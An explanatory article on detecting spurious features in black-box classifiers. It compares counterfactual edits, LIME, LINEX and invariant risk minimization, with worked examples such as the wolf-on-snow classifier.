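# Changing a single input to find the spurious features a black-box model relies on

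## What can a changed copy of one input show about a model?

A machine-learning model trained on labelled examples can arrive at the right label for a reason that has nothing to do with the task. A spurious feature is a property that correlates with the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for the answer. If nearly every wolf in a photo collection stands on snow, a classifier can score well on that collection by detecting snow. Researchers often call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to answer arithmetic questions. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) recounts that the horse was exploiting signals unrelated to the sums.

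One way to look for such a feature is to alter a copy of a single input and compare the model's outputs for the original and the copy. If the two differ only in the snow, and the model's answer changes, then the snow made the difference for that photo. The altered copy is a variant, which much of the literature calls a counterfactual. The model is a fixed function f from inputs to outputs. This procedure doesn't adjust its internal weights, unlike methods that train a new model to ignore unstable features.

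How the changed copies are made determines how much access to the model the examiner needs. Query access means submitting an input and reading the output, either a label or a score for each label. A model that the examiner can only query is a black box. *UNBOX* (2026) works in a strict version of this setting, where the examiner also has no training data. Gradient access goes much further, letting the examiner compute how the output responds to a tiny change in each part of the input, such as each pixel.

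The phrase "black box" often covers both explanations that people can understand without knowing a model's internals and methods that work without access to those internals. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) uses the phrase in the first sense. Its search for explanations uses a gradient-based optimiser, which is efficient because modern models are differentiable. For images, *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) compares a query-only method with four earlier ones, all of which need gradients. Anyone examining a commercial model through a web interface usually has no access to gradients.

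### Correlation, reliance and error

The sentence "this model uses a spurious feature" combines three claims: the feature correlates with the label in the data, the model relies on the feature, and relying on it is wrong for the task. A model can ignore a feature that correlates with the label, or rely on one that is good evidence for it.

A correlation between a word and a label is a property of the dataset, and it can be found by counting, without running a model. MNLI is a large collection of sentence pairs, labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports an odds ratio of 2.86 between the word "never" and the contradiction label in MNLI, meaning that the odds of that label are 2.86 times as high when the word is present as when it is absent. A significance test, repeated on held-out data, guards against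 coincidence.

A model relies on a feature if its output changes when the feature changes and the rest of the input stays the same. The figure of 2.86 does not show that BERT, a 2018 language model, uses the word "never" after training on MNLI. Ravuru and Srivastava test for reliance in two steps. They first check whether the model too often predicts the label a cue suggests on existing examples that contain the cue but have a different correct label. This is only a screen, because those examples may have other things in common. They then use a language model to rewrite examples, removing the cue while preserving how the two sentences relate, and measure how far the probability of the suggested label falls.

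Of ten candidate features, nine passed this test for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a related model. Features tied to the contradiction label moved BERT and left RoBERTa alone. Both models had learned from the same data, so the correlations were identical and only the reliance differed. In a sentiment task none of the candidate features turned out to matter to the model at all. (Where several cues occurred in one input, the rewrites by default removed them together, so the credit given to any single cue is looser than the counts suggest.)

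An edit that changes the output shows that the edited feature causes the model's answer, but not that it causes anything in the world. Wachter and colleagues make this distinction explicitly, with the example of a person who trusts someone for being a Capricorn. The star sign fully explains the trust but has no bearing on whether the trust is deserved.

The remaining claim is that the reliance is an error. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, but machine-learning researchers seldom use this definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found 12 that did. Researchers far more often called a correlation spurious because it would not hold on new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), did harm (80), or would not be used by a human (53). Some papers gave several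 of these reasons.

Sometimes all of these reasons agree. One pneumonia detector picked up a metal token that technicians place in the corner of a chest X-ray, in slightly different positions at different hospitals, and it is hard to find a reading of the task on which that is acceptable. In other cases they pull apart:

- Online comments that mention minority groups really are more often abusive. The correlation is stable, and a filter that uses it will still punish innocent mentions.
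- Tidal range and the brightness of the night sky correlate because the moon drives both. That is spurious by the statistician's definition, and it is a serviceable way to predict one from the other.
- A photo that the ImageNet collection files under "tench", a fish, shows an angler posing with the catch. The angler is irrelevant only because the task allows one label per picture and "angler" is not on the list.

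Queries alone cannot show whether a feature is spurious, however many are run. A query returns an output, but deciding whether that output should depend on snow requires knowing what the classifier is for. The same distinction exists in law. Wachter and colleagues note that showing that race influenced a decision does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, since there may be a justification. The judgement is not arbitrary, though. It needs an argument about the task, which is more convincing if somebody makes it before seeing which features turn up.

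### Searching for a flip, or choosing the feature first

There are two ways to arrive at a variant, and they answer different questions. A decision-flipping variant comes out of a search for the smallest realistic change that alters the model's answer. Write x for the original input, x' for the variant and d for some measure of distance between them. The search is then:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) having a different label and x′ being realistic.

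The formulation comes from Wachter and colleagues. They hold the model's weights fixed and adjust the input until the output reaches a chosen target y′, whereas training adjusts the weights to fit fixed examples. They minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where d is the distance between the original input x and the changed input x′, and λ sets the weight given to missing the target. They raise λ until the output is close enough to y′. In their standard example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earned £30,000 but would have approved it if the applicant had earned £45,000.

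The changes the search finds depend on the distance measure d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then searched for the change that would bring each student to an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search gave race values such as 0.3 and −0.4, though only 0 and 1 were valid. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search changed one student's grade-point average to 8.4 and another's to −1.6. When they scaled each variable by its spread in the data, the grades stayed plausible and the search changed the exam scores instead.

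Their equation has no term for realism. They raise this as an unsolved problem, and it is worst for images, where a faint pattern of pixel noise can flip a classifier's output without changing anything a person can see. Such a variant is close to the original but reveals nothing a human could call a feature. Later image methods therefore use a generator, an image model that restricts the search to plausible pictures.

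A variant can show that a model relies on a feature, but not that the model ignores one. When the search on the law-school data restricted race to 0 or 1, the variants it found for Black students changed race to white. The search looks for variants close to the original, so it would have left race unchanged if the prediction had not depended on it. A variant that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because many different changes may cross the decision boundary and the search returns only a small one.

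In a targeted edit, the examiner first chooses a feature, then changes it and records the difference in the model's output, f(x′) − f(x). *CEBaB* (Abraham et al., 2022) calls this difference the individual causal concept effect and measures it on pairs of reviews that people wrote to differ in one concept. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal et al., 2019) calls the average over many inputs the causal concept effect. This is the average treatment effect of ordinary causal inference, with a concept as the treatment. An average near zero can mean that the feature does nothing, or that it raises the score on some inputs and lowers it on others.

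Recording the score as well as the label shows how much an edit changed the model's output. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, examined a toxicity classifier that had already been through training meant to stop it from treating mentions of identity groups as signs of toxicity. They appended the word "christianity" to toxic comments. One score fell from 0.52 to 0.49, another from 0.52 to 0.48 and a third from 0.51 to 0.45. Since the threshold is 0.5, all three comments became "non-toxic", but the scores fell by only 0.03 to 0.06, and the comments had started within 0.02 of the threshold. A comment at 0.90 might well have kept its label after the same edit. The classifier does still rely on the word, but as a sign that a comment is non-toxic, which is the opposite of the bias that the earlier training was meant to remove.

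A targeted edit can test whether a model relies on a suspected feature, and the result can be negative, but the edit can't reveal features nobody suspected. Searching for a change that flips the model's prediction can reveal such features, but someone must then compare the two inputs and work out what changed.

### The wolf on the snow

Suppose a classifier sorts photos into wolves and dogs and gives each photo a score for "wolf", with 0.5 as the threshold. The numbers below are invented.

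| Photo | Score for "wolf" | Change | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow (original) | 0.92 | | wolf |
| Same wolf, snow turned to grass | 0.31 | −0.61 | dog |
| Wolf turned into a dog, same snow | 0.88 | −0.04 | wolf |

Changing the ground removes most of the score, while changing the animal barely affects it, so for this photo the classifier relies far more on the background than on the animal. The background is the wrong thing to rely on because the task is to name the animal, and the figures in the table don't show that.

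Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, call a counterfactual true if it flips the prediction by altering a valid feature, and false if it does so by altering a spurious one. The wolf on grass is a false counterfactual because the prediction flipped although the animal is still a wolf. The dog on snow is neither, because the prediction didn't flip; if it had scored 0.10, it would have been a true counterfactual. False counterfactuals are the useful kind for finding spurious features, and despite their name they can accurately show what the model depends on.

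The model can't be used to tell true counterfactuals from false ones, because every variant was constructed to change its answer. Hackstein and Bender instead have a teacher, ideally a human expert, label each variant. If the teacher's label also changes, the counterfactual counts as true. This works well when only one thing has changed. But if a search changes both the animal and the background and returns a dog on grass, the teacher labels it "dog" and the variant counts as true, even though the table shows that the grass alone would have changed the model's answer.

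*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) shows both kinds in tissue images. Pathologists tell a growing ovarian follicle from a primordial one by its extra layers of granulosa cells. One variant changed the prediction from "growing" to "primordial" by removing those cells, which is a true counterfactual. Another changed it from "primordial" to "growing" by enlarging the follicle without adding cells.

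The wolf example comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They deliberately trained a faulty classifier on 20 photos, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, so "snow" is only an approximate name for the feature.

### What test accuracy and heat maps leave out

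People usually check a classifier by measuring its accuracy on a held-out test set, examples kept back from training. If those examples come from the same collection as the training data, they carry the same correlation. The test wolves also stand on snow, so a model that only detects snow still scores well. Ribeiro and colleagues measured this problem with a text classifier that separates posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The training posts had headers and author names that revealed the topic. The classifier scored 94.0% on held-out posts from the same collection but 57.3% on newly gathered web pages, not far above chance. A version trained after people had removed many of these clues scored 88.6% and 69.0%, so choosing by test accuracy would have meant picking the model that did worse on the new pages.

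Models with equal accuracy can respond differently to the same edits. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) kept a model's internal representation fixed and replaced only the final classifier. Accuracy hardly changed, but the edited inputs that flipped the model's answer changed substantially.

High accuracy can also mean that a model relies on a spurious feature only slightly. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, studied a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars using features from DINOv3, a recent vision model. Editing the rail tracks produced 40 verified flips, which exposed a previously unreported shortcut. These flips show that the tracks can change a decision, but not how often they do, and the classifier still averaged 96.4% accuracy across the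 four combinations of car type and tracks.

The other common tool is attribution, which scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. A heat map shows these scores as colours over an image. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, distributes the output backwards through the network, layer by layer, so that each pixel gets a share and the shares add up to the output. Heat maps and similar methods work well when the spurious feature is confined to one place. Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students ten of the husky classifier's predictions, and 12 of them mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw which image regions had influenced the predictions, 25 mentioned it, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

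Colour, texture, blur and size belong to the whole object or the whole picture, so a heat map cannot mark a specific place for them. *Explaining in Style* (2021) adds that a heat map indicates where a change would matter but not what the change should be. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023), the heat maps for a classifier that detects big noses and another that detects pointy noses highlight the same patch of face. Edited faces distinguish the two classifiers, because edits that raise one score tend to lower the other.

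Bender and colleagues started from an accurate follicle detector whose heat maps did not show the expected attention to cell layers, or what the detector used instead. The edited images pointed to size as the problem. However, to make the editing easier, the researchers masked the surroundings of each follicle and trained a separate classifier on the masked images. The edits therefore establish that this second classifier relies on size, but only suggest that the original detector does.

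Heat maps may draw attention away from features such as background and colour. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports a user study in which participants who saw the maps talked more about legs, tails and outlines, while those who did not brought up background and colour more often. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) found in controlled tests that attribution was least dependable for features such as a blurred background when the viewer did not already know what to look for.

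## How does explaining one decision differ from training a model to ignore unstable features?

Edited photos and heat maps describe a model that already exists. Another response to spurious features is to train a new model that ignores them. The best-known method that attempts this is invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). The terms "stable" and "unstable" features appear in both lines of work, and one explanation method, LINEX, borrows its central idea from IRM. But "unstable" means something different in each, and readers who miss the difference can easily conclude, wrongly, that a stable explanation contains no spurious features.

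### Training across environments

Arjovsky and colleagues begin with a classifier for cows and camels. Most photos of cows show green pasture and most photos of camels show desert, so a network can do well in training by detecting the landscape, and then fail on a cow on a beach. They call a correlation "spurious" when it is unlikely to hold on new data, which is the sense of the word that Bell and Wang found most common.

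Photos pooled into one dataset don't show which correlations will hold under new conditions. Researchers usually shuffle their data before splitting it, which makes the training and test sets similar but discards information about how the sources differed. IRM keeps the sources separate and treats each as an environment, a subset of data gathered under its own conditions. In the cow example, each country is an environment, and pasture appears behind 80% of the cows in one and 90% in another.

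Suppose that cows and camels are equally common, and that pasture appears behind 80% of cows and 20% of camels in country A, and behind 90% of cows and 10% of camels in country B. An animal pictured on pasture is then a cow with probability 0.8 in country A and 0.9 in country B, so no single rule based on the background gives the right probability in both. A rule based on the animal's shape can, if a cow-shaped animal is equally likely to be a cow in both countries.

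IRM turns this into a constraint. Split the model into a representation Φ, which converts the input into features, and a classifier w, which converts the features into an answer. Write Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e. The objective is:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w being the classifier that minimises Rᵉ(·∘Φ) in every training environment e.

The same classifier w must be the best available in each environment separately. Ordinary training (empirical risk minimization) minimizes the loss on the pooled data without this constraint.

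Each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own, which makes the exact version hard to solve. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ‖∇Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], where the gradient is with respect to w, at w = 1.

The gradient shows whether multiplying the model's outputs by slightly more or less than 1 would lower the loss in environment e. If it would, the penalty is positive. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

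An example from the same paper shows what the constraint excludes. A quantity Y equals its cause X₁ plus noise, and an effect X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The variance of X₁ and of the noise in Y is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. Regressing Y on X₁ and X₂ gives them weights of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a weight of 1 in both environments. Ordinary training would rely almost entirely on X₂, which works until something other than Y changes X₂.

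Arjovsky and colleagues also tested IRM on images of handwritten digits, labelled by whether the digit was below five. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that the digit's shape predicted the label 75% of the time, and then coloured each image red or green. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training produced a network with 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test. IRM's network scored 70.8% and 66.9%. A network that saw only greyscale images scored 73.5% and 73.0%, so IRM recovered most of the test accuracy possible without colour. IRM's network scored lower in training than the ordinary one because it gave up colour, which predicted the label better than shape did in both training environments.

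### Where the gains disappear

IRM needs environments whose distributions differ but which share the same stable relation. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that two random subsets of one dataset are useless for this because both follow the same distribution. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable produces differences, but it can also introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the stable relation.

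Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure this diversity with a number γ, which reflects how far the average values of the spurious features shift between environments when the valid features stay the same. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the valid features. For example, if pasture appeared behind 90% of cows and 10% of camels in both countries, nothing in the data would lead IRM to drop it. When the environments differ in enough directions, the amount of data needed is proportional to 1/γ² in one setting they analyse, so a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones. Zhou and colleagues also construct cases in which an exhaustive search would find the valid feature but no efficient algorithm can, assuming a related search problem is as hard as they suppose.

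Two of IRM's inventors later found that, on average, it did no better than ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, trained 45,900 networks to compare nine algorithms on seven image datasets under equal conditions. No algorithm beat the average accuracy of ordinary training by more than one point. IRM averaged 66.0% and ordinary training 67.0%. Even on the coloured digits, where IRM had first succeeded, it scored 51.8% against 52.0% for ordinary training, averaged over the choice of test environment.

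The digits result depends on how the experimenter chooses λ and the other settings. Those figures come from the settings with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz instead chose the settings with the best accuracy in the test environment, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. So IRM can produce a network that largely ignores colour, but the usual selection rule rejects such a network because it scores lower on any validation data in which colour still predicts the label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that choosing by test accuracy isn't a fair benchmark, since a practitioner wouldn't have the test data. Delzer and Bender cite four later benchmark studies and describe the results as mixed, with ordinary training sometimes matching or beating newer methods.

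Theoretical work adds two reasons for caution. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a simple setting in which IRM selects an invariant predictor that does worse in new environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a non-linear model that agrees with the best invariant predictor on all but a fraction p of observations. The model's error rates can differ between environments only through that fraction, so their variance is at most p²/4. With p = 0.01, this is at most 0.000025, so the model's behaviour on the remaining 1% would hardly affect a penalty on such differences.

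IRM can still work well when its conditions hold. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) built nine text-classification experiments in which a shortcut varied in strength between two training environments and then reversed at test time. In some, the shortcut was an inserted word that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. IRM beat ordinary training in all nine experiments, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data that resembled the training data. Only the final layer was trainable, so the comparison isolates the effect of the objective but is weaker evidence about training a whole network.

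Grunenwald and colleagues review earlier results that were weaker when researchers used naturally occurring environments, such as the genres of text in MNLI, than when they built environments around a known bias. This limits IRM as a way to discover spurious features, because people who already suspect a shortcut are best placed to build environments that expose it.

### Starting from a fixed model

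Explaining a single decision avoids the need for environments, because it has a different aim.

| | Invariant risk minimization | Explaining one decision |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Labelled data from several environments | One input and a fixed model |
| What varies | The environment, while training adjusts the model's weights | The input, while the weights stay fixed |
| Result | A new model | An account of the existing model |
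| True labels | Needed | Not needed |
| An "unstable" feature | Its relation to the label differs between environments | Its measured effect on the output differs between runs or between similar inputs |

The difference over labels matters most. In *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary*, Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020) observe that "everything looks relevant for a dataset of size 1". Their example is two second-hand books of chess puzzles. One has hand-drawn arrows showing the right moves, and the other has the solutions written out. A reader with only one of the books could solve every puzzle in it without learning chess, and nothing in that book would show that the shortcut fails elsewhere.

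One labelled photo of a wolf can't show whether the animal or the snow justifies the label. A thousand altered copies wouldn't help, because they would come with only the model's predictions, not true labels.

The two methods also fail in different ways. If IRM goes wrong, it produces an inaccurate model, and labelled data from a new environment can expose the error. A wrong explanation doesn't change the model, but it misinforms its reader. Checking an explanation requires comparing it with the model's behaviour, and an accurate explanation of a bad model should show the model's flaws.

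### How LIME explains a decision

The best-known method of this kind is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced it in the same paper as the wolf and husky classifier. LIME needs only query access. It relies on the idea that, however complicated a model is overall, a simple weighted sum of features may approximate it near one input. The procedure has four steps:

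1. Make many altered copies of the input. For a row of numbers, add random noise to the values. For a photo, divide it into patches and hide a random selection. For a text, delete random words.
2. Query the model on every copy and record its score.
3. Give copies close to the original more influence than distant ones.
4. Fit a linear model to the scores, usually with a limit that keeps the number of features small.

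LIME finds the weights v that minimise Σᵢ πᵢ(f(zᵢ) − v·zᵢ)², where zᵢ is a copy, f(zᵢ) is the model's score for it, πᵢ is its influence, and v includes a constant term. These weights are the attribution. A positive weight means the feature raises the score near this input.

In the invented wolf example, the original photo scored 0.92, the wolf on grass 0.31 and the dog on snow 0.88. Suppose that a dog on grass scores 0.27. A constant of 0.27, plus 0.61 for snow and 0.04 for the wolf, reproduces all four scores exactly, so LIME would return those weights no matter which copies it gave more influence.

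Now suppose the dog on grass scores 0.05. Snow then adds 0.61 to the score when the animal is a wolf and 0.83 when it is a dog, so no single weight is correct. LIME will report a weight between the two that depends on the mix of copies. If all four copies count equally, snow gets 0.72.

Real inputs have many more features, and LIME uses only a random sample of the possible copies. A second run draws different copies and can give different weights. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) lists the number of copies and the fitting procedure as further sources of variation. The weights can also depend on the definition of "close". In a synthetic example from the paper, one class lies in a strip between two regions of the other class. Widening the neighbourhood changes LIME's weights little for a point well inside a region, but considerably for a point near the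 edge of the strip. Using more copies reduces the randomness, but each copy requires a query, which providers of commercial models may charge for.

Similar inputs can also receive different explanations without any measurement error, because the model responds differently to them. If its response to a feature changes sharply between two neighbouring inputs, accurate explanations of the two should differ, and a method that makes the explanations agree hides that change.

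There is still a practical reason for explanations of similar inputs to agree. Dhurandhar and colleagues give the example of telling one loan applicant to increase their salary and another, with a very similar profile, to decrease it. Even if both statements described the model correctly, neither applicant would have much reason to trust the advice.

### Bringing invariance to one input

Dhurandhar and colleagues designed LINEX ("locally invariant explanations") to produce steadier weights. They start from the same kind of altered copies as LIME and make their own environments by bootstrapping, which means drawing copies at random and allowing repeats. Two such samples serve as two local environments, and the model's scores replace the labels.

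LINEX then sets up a game between the environments. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, by Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, had already shown that IRM's invariant predictors correspond to the Nash equilibria of a game, states in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. In LINEX each environment has its own list of weights, v_A or v_B, and the explanation is their sum. The algorithm holds v_B fixed and chooses v_A to make the sum fit environment A as closely as possible. It then holds v_A fixed and chooses v_B to fit environment B in the same way. It repeats these two steps until the weights stop changing.

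Two constraints limit the choices. The absolute values of the summed weights may not add up to more than t, which pushes the weights of unimportant features to zero, much as in LIME. Each entry of v_A and v_B must also lie between −γ and γ. (This γ is unrelated to the measure of diversity used by Zhou and colleagues.) Without this second limit, if the best sum differed between the two environments, each turn would cancel the last with a larger number and the process would never settle.

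Theorem 1 in the LINEX paper gives the outcome for two environments. Let a and b be the weights that an ordinary least-squares fit would give one feature in environments A and B:

- if a and b have opposite signs, the final weight is 0;
- if they have the same sign, the final weight is whichever is closer to 0.

The theorem assumes that the features vary independently in the local samples. Independent random noise satisfies this, but realistic copies generally won't, because real features tend to vary together. The theorem also assumes that t is at least γ times the number of features, so that the limit on the total has no effect. And γ must be at least as large as the smaller of two agreeing weights, because a lower limit would shrink the result.

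Take three features, with local weights of (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) in environment A and (1.5, 0.8, 0.7) in environment B:

| Feature | Environment A | Environment B | LINEX | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

These numbers come from the environments taking turns to adjust their weights. All the weights start at zero, and the limit γ is 2.0. For feature 1, environment A first sets its weight to 2.0. The best sum for environment B is 1.5, so B sets its weight to −0.5. A weight of 2.5 would now improve environment A's fit, but that exceeds the limit, so the sum stays at 1.5.

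For feature 2, environment A's weight moves to −1.0 and environment B's to 1.8, for a sum of 0.8. On the next turns, A's weight would have to reach −2.8 but stops at the limit of −2.0, and B's would then have to reach 2.8 but stops at 2.0. The two weights cancel, and neither can move any further. Feature 3 settles like feature 1 with the roles reversed, so environment B's weight ends at 2.0 and environment A's at −1.5.

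Parascandolo and colleagues apply a similar rule during training. Their algorithm skips the update to a weight when the update has the same direction in too few environments. They compare this rule to a logical "and", and ordinary averaging to a logical "or", because averaging can keep a pattern that helps in only one environment.

The rule is stricter than averaging, which can be a drawback. If a feature had weights of −1.0 and 3.0 in two environments, the average would be 1.0 but LINEX would give 0, even though the model responds strongly to the feature in both. A weight of zero from LINEX can therefore mean that the feature has no effect or that its effect changes direction. With three environments, LINEX gives the median, so a feature with weights of −1.0, 0.8 and 0.9 is kept at 0.8 even though its weights differ in sign.

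The way LINEX makes its environments also weakens the comparison with IRM. Its two bootstrap samples of the same copies closely resemble the random subsets that Arjovsky and colleagues rejected as insufficiently diverse. As the number of copies grows, the two samples give nearly the same weights, and LINEX's answer approaches that of an ordinary fit. Much of the disagreement LINEX removes must therefore come from small samples. Removing it is useful, but it is different from finding features whose effect really varies around the input.

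Dhurandhar and colleagues show the stronger effect in a synthetic example with two environments, whose noise had variances of 0.5 and 2.0. One feature's effect rose steeply and then fell near the chosen point. Fitting each environment separately gave this feature weights of −0.033 and 0.084, fitting the pooled data gave 0.029, and LINEX gave 0.

### How much LINEX improves on LIME

Dhurandhar and colleagues compared LINEX with LIME and related methods on two tabular datasets, two image datasets and a set of film reviews. LINEX did significantly better in 21 of 40 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. Its advantage was mostly stability. LINEX makes the same number of queries as LIME but took about two and a half times as long to run.

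The clearest gain was on IRIS, a small dataset of flower measurements. Inconsistency, measured as the total difference between the weights for one flower and those for similar flowers, fell from 0.319 with LIME to 0.044 with LINEX. The explanations matched the model's own scores about as closely as before, with an average error of 0.013 against 0.015.

Averaging LIME's weights over the two bootstrap samples, without the game, reduced inconsistency to 0.143, which is more than half of that gain. LIME also had only ten altered copies of each flower from which to estimate the effects of four measurements. On a medical survey with 500 copies per person, LIME was already stable. It scored 0.981 and LINEX scored 0.979, where 1 means that every feature kept the same sign across similar people. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the comparison fits the view that LINEX helps most when samples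 are small.

On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing, LINEX's stability came with a worse fit to the classifier. The average gap between the explanation's score and the classifier's own was 0.100 with LINEX, compared with 0.001 with MeLIME, a version of LIME that uses a trained generator to make realistic copies. Dhurandhar and colleagues suspect that MeLIME fits each image too closely. When they applied each explanation to similar images instead, the errors were much closer, at 0.277 for MeLIME and 0.304 for LINEX.

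Another test checked whether the classifier relied on the pixels that each method ranked highest, by replacing them with the background value and querying the classifier again. Replacing LINEX's pixels changed the scores and labels more than replacing MeLIME's. This is better evidence than stability because it tests the explanation against the model.

The result was different for six images that appeared to lie near the boundary between two classes. Removing the top 15% of MeLIME's pixels changed all six labels, three of them from "sneaker" to "sandal", while removing LINEX's top 15% changed none. The researchers consider such cases rare, but these cases matter in a search for variants that flip the decision, because a small change near a boundary is enough to alter the label and LINEX can leave out the feature responsible.

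The only practical trial used a large financial institution's fraud detector, which was about 91% accurate. The institution's experts judged that LINEX's attributions made sense for 913 of 1,000 invoices, especially in their signs. For example, a low country perception index indicates high risk, and LINEX usually gave the index a negative weight, while LIME often gave it a positive one. Dhurandhar and colleagues don't report how many of LIME's attributions made sense to the experts.

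### A stable weight for a bad reason

Suppose the wolf classifier adds 0.61 to its score whenever there is snow, whatever else is in the photo. Snow will then get a weight of about 0.61 in every local environment and in every similar photo. LINEX keeps the feature, because its rule removes only weights that change sign. A faint texture that raises the score in one sample and lowers it in the other gets a weight of zero. A spurious feature therefore stays in the explanation if the model relies on it consistently.

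LINEX doesn't use the true label, so a larger sample or a better choice of γ would not help it separate spurious features from valid ones. If someone used the same classifier to find photos taken in winter, snow would be a valid feature, but LINEX would return the same weights.

A model's response to a spurious feature is also likely to be consistent, because training tends to produce a steady response to a feature that steadily predicted the label, as snow did for wolves. IRM uses labels, so it can remove such a feature, but only if the feature's relation to the label differs between environments. If wolves stood on snow equally often in every environment, a model trained with IRM could also rely on snow.

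Some of the confusion comes from the word "spurious". Dhurandhar and colleagues use it for features that seem important only for one example rather than for the whole class. Stability does count against a feature being spurious in that sense, but not if "spurious" means that the feature isn't a valid reason for the answer. Dhurandhar and colleagues also hope that better environments might identify features that are "causal" to the local decision, but snow is causal in that sense whenever removing it changes the score.

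An unstable effect also doesn't prove that a feature is spurious, since a valid feature can have one. For example, raising the dose of a drug may help up to a point and then do harm. A model that has learned this correctly will predict that a higher dose improves the outcome just below the best dose and worsens it just above. The effect would have opposite signs in two local environments on either side of the best dose, so LINEX would give the dose a weight of zero.

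The experts' verdict on the invoices has a related weakness, because they judged whether the explanations matched their knowledge of fraud. If the detector had wrongly learned to treat a low country index as a sign of safety, the experts would have marked down an accurate explanation. To learn how the detector treats the index, someone would have to change it on an invoice and query the detector again.

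The same problem affects the images that Dhurandhar and colleagues present as successes. In one photo of a dog, LINEX highlights the head and legs, while MeLIME also marks some of the background. They consider LINEX's map better because it concentrates on the animal. But if the classifier uses the background, MeLIME's map is more informative for finding spurious features.

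## How is an image altered until a classifier changes its answer?

LIME and LINEX leave the photo unchanged, so the reader has to imagine how the classifier would score a different one. Searching for a version that changes the classifier's answer produces that different photo. For images, however, the smallest change that flips the answer is usually invisible.

### Why the smallest change is invisible

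A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each with a range of 255 steps from darkest to brightest. Suppose that moving any one number across its whole range shifts a linear classifier's log-odds of "wolf" by 0.01 on average, upwards for some numbers and downwards for others. Moving every number by one step in the direction that lowers the score would be invisible, but it would reduce the log-odds by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. That takes a "wolf" score from 0.92 down to 0.03. The classifier's figures are invented, and real networks aren't linear, but tiny shifts can add up in them too.

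Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. It shows that the model responds to that pattern of tiny shifts, but nobody can say what the pattern depicts, let alone whether a wolf classifier should depend on it.

The usual remedy is to let a generator restrict the search to realistic images. The generator G turns a code z into an image, and the search adjusts z instead of the pixels. The gradient it follows is

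∇f(G(z)) = Jᵀ∇f(x), with x = G(z),

where J holds the derivative of every pixel with respect to every entry of z. A pattern of pixels that G cannot draw drops out of this product.

But the restriction also means that the search can return only images the generator can produce. If the generator was trained on photos in which every wolf stood on snow, it may be unable to produce a wolf on grass, the variant that would show that the classifier relies on snow.

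### Generators that learn from the classifier

The early methods used generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration gives a generator a photo and a requested change in the classifier's score. *DISSECT* (2021) describes the losses used to train the generator. The discriminator's loss keeps the images realistic, and another loss penalises any gap between the requested score and the classifier's actual score. Two more train the generator to return the original photo when no change is requested, and to recover it when a later request reverses an earlier one. Increasing the requested change in steps produces a series of images in which the relevant feature becomes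 more pronounced.

*DISSECT* points out that the method finds only one way to change the classifier's answer. If a classifier relies on both snow and fur colour, the series may change both together or only one of them.

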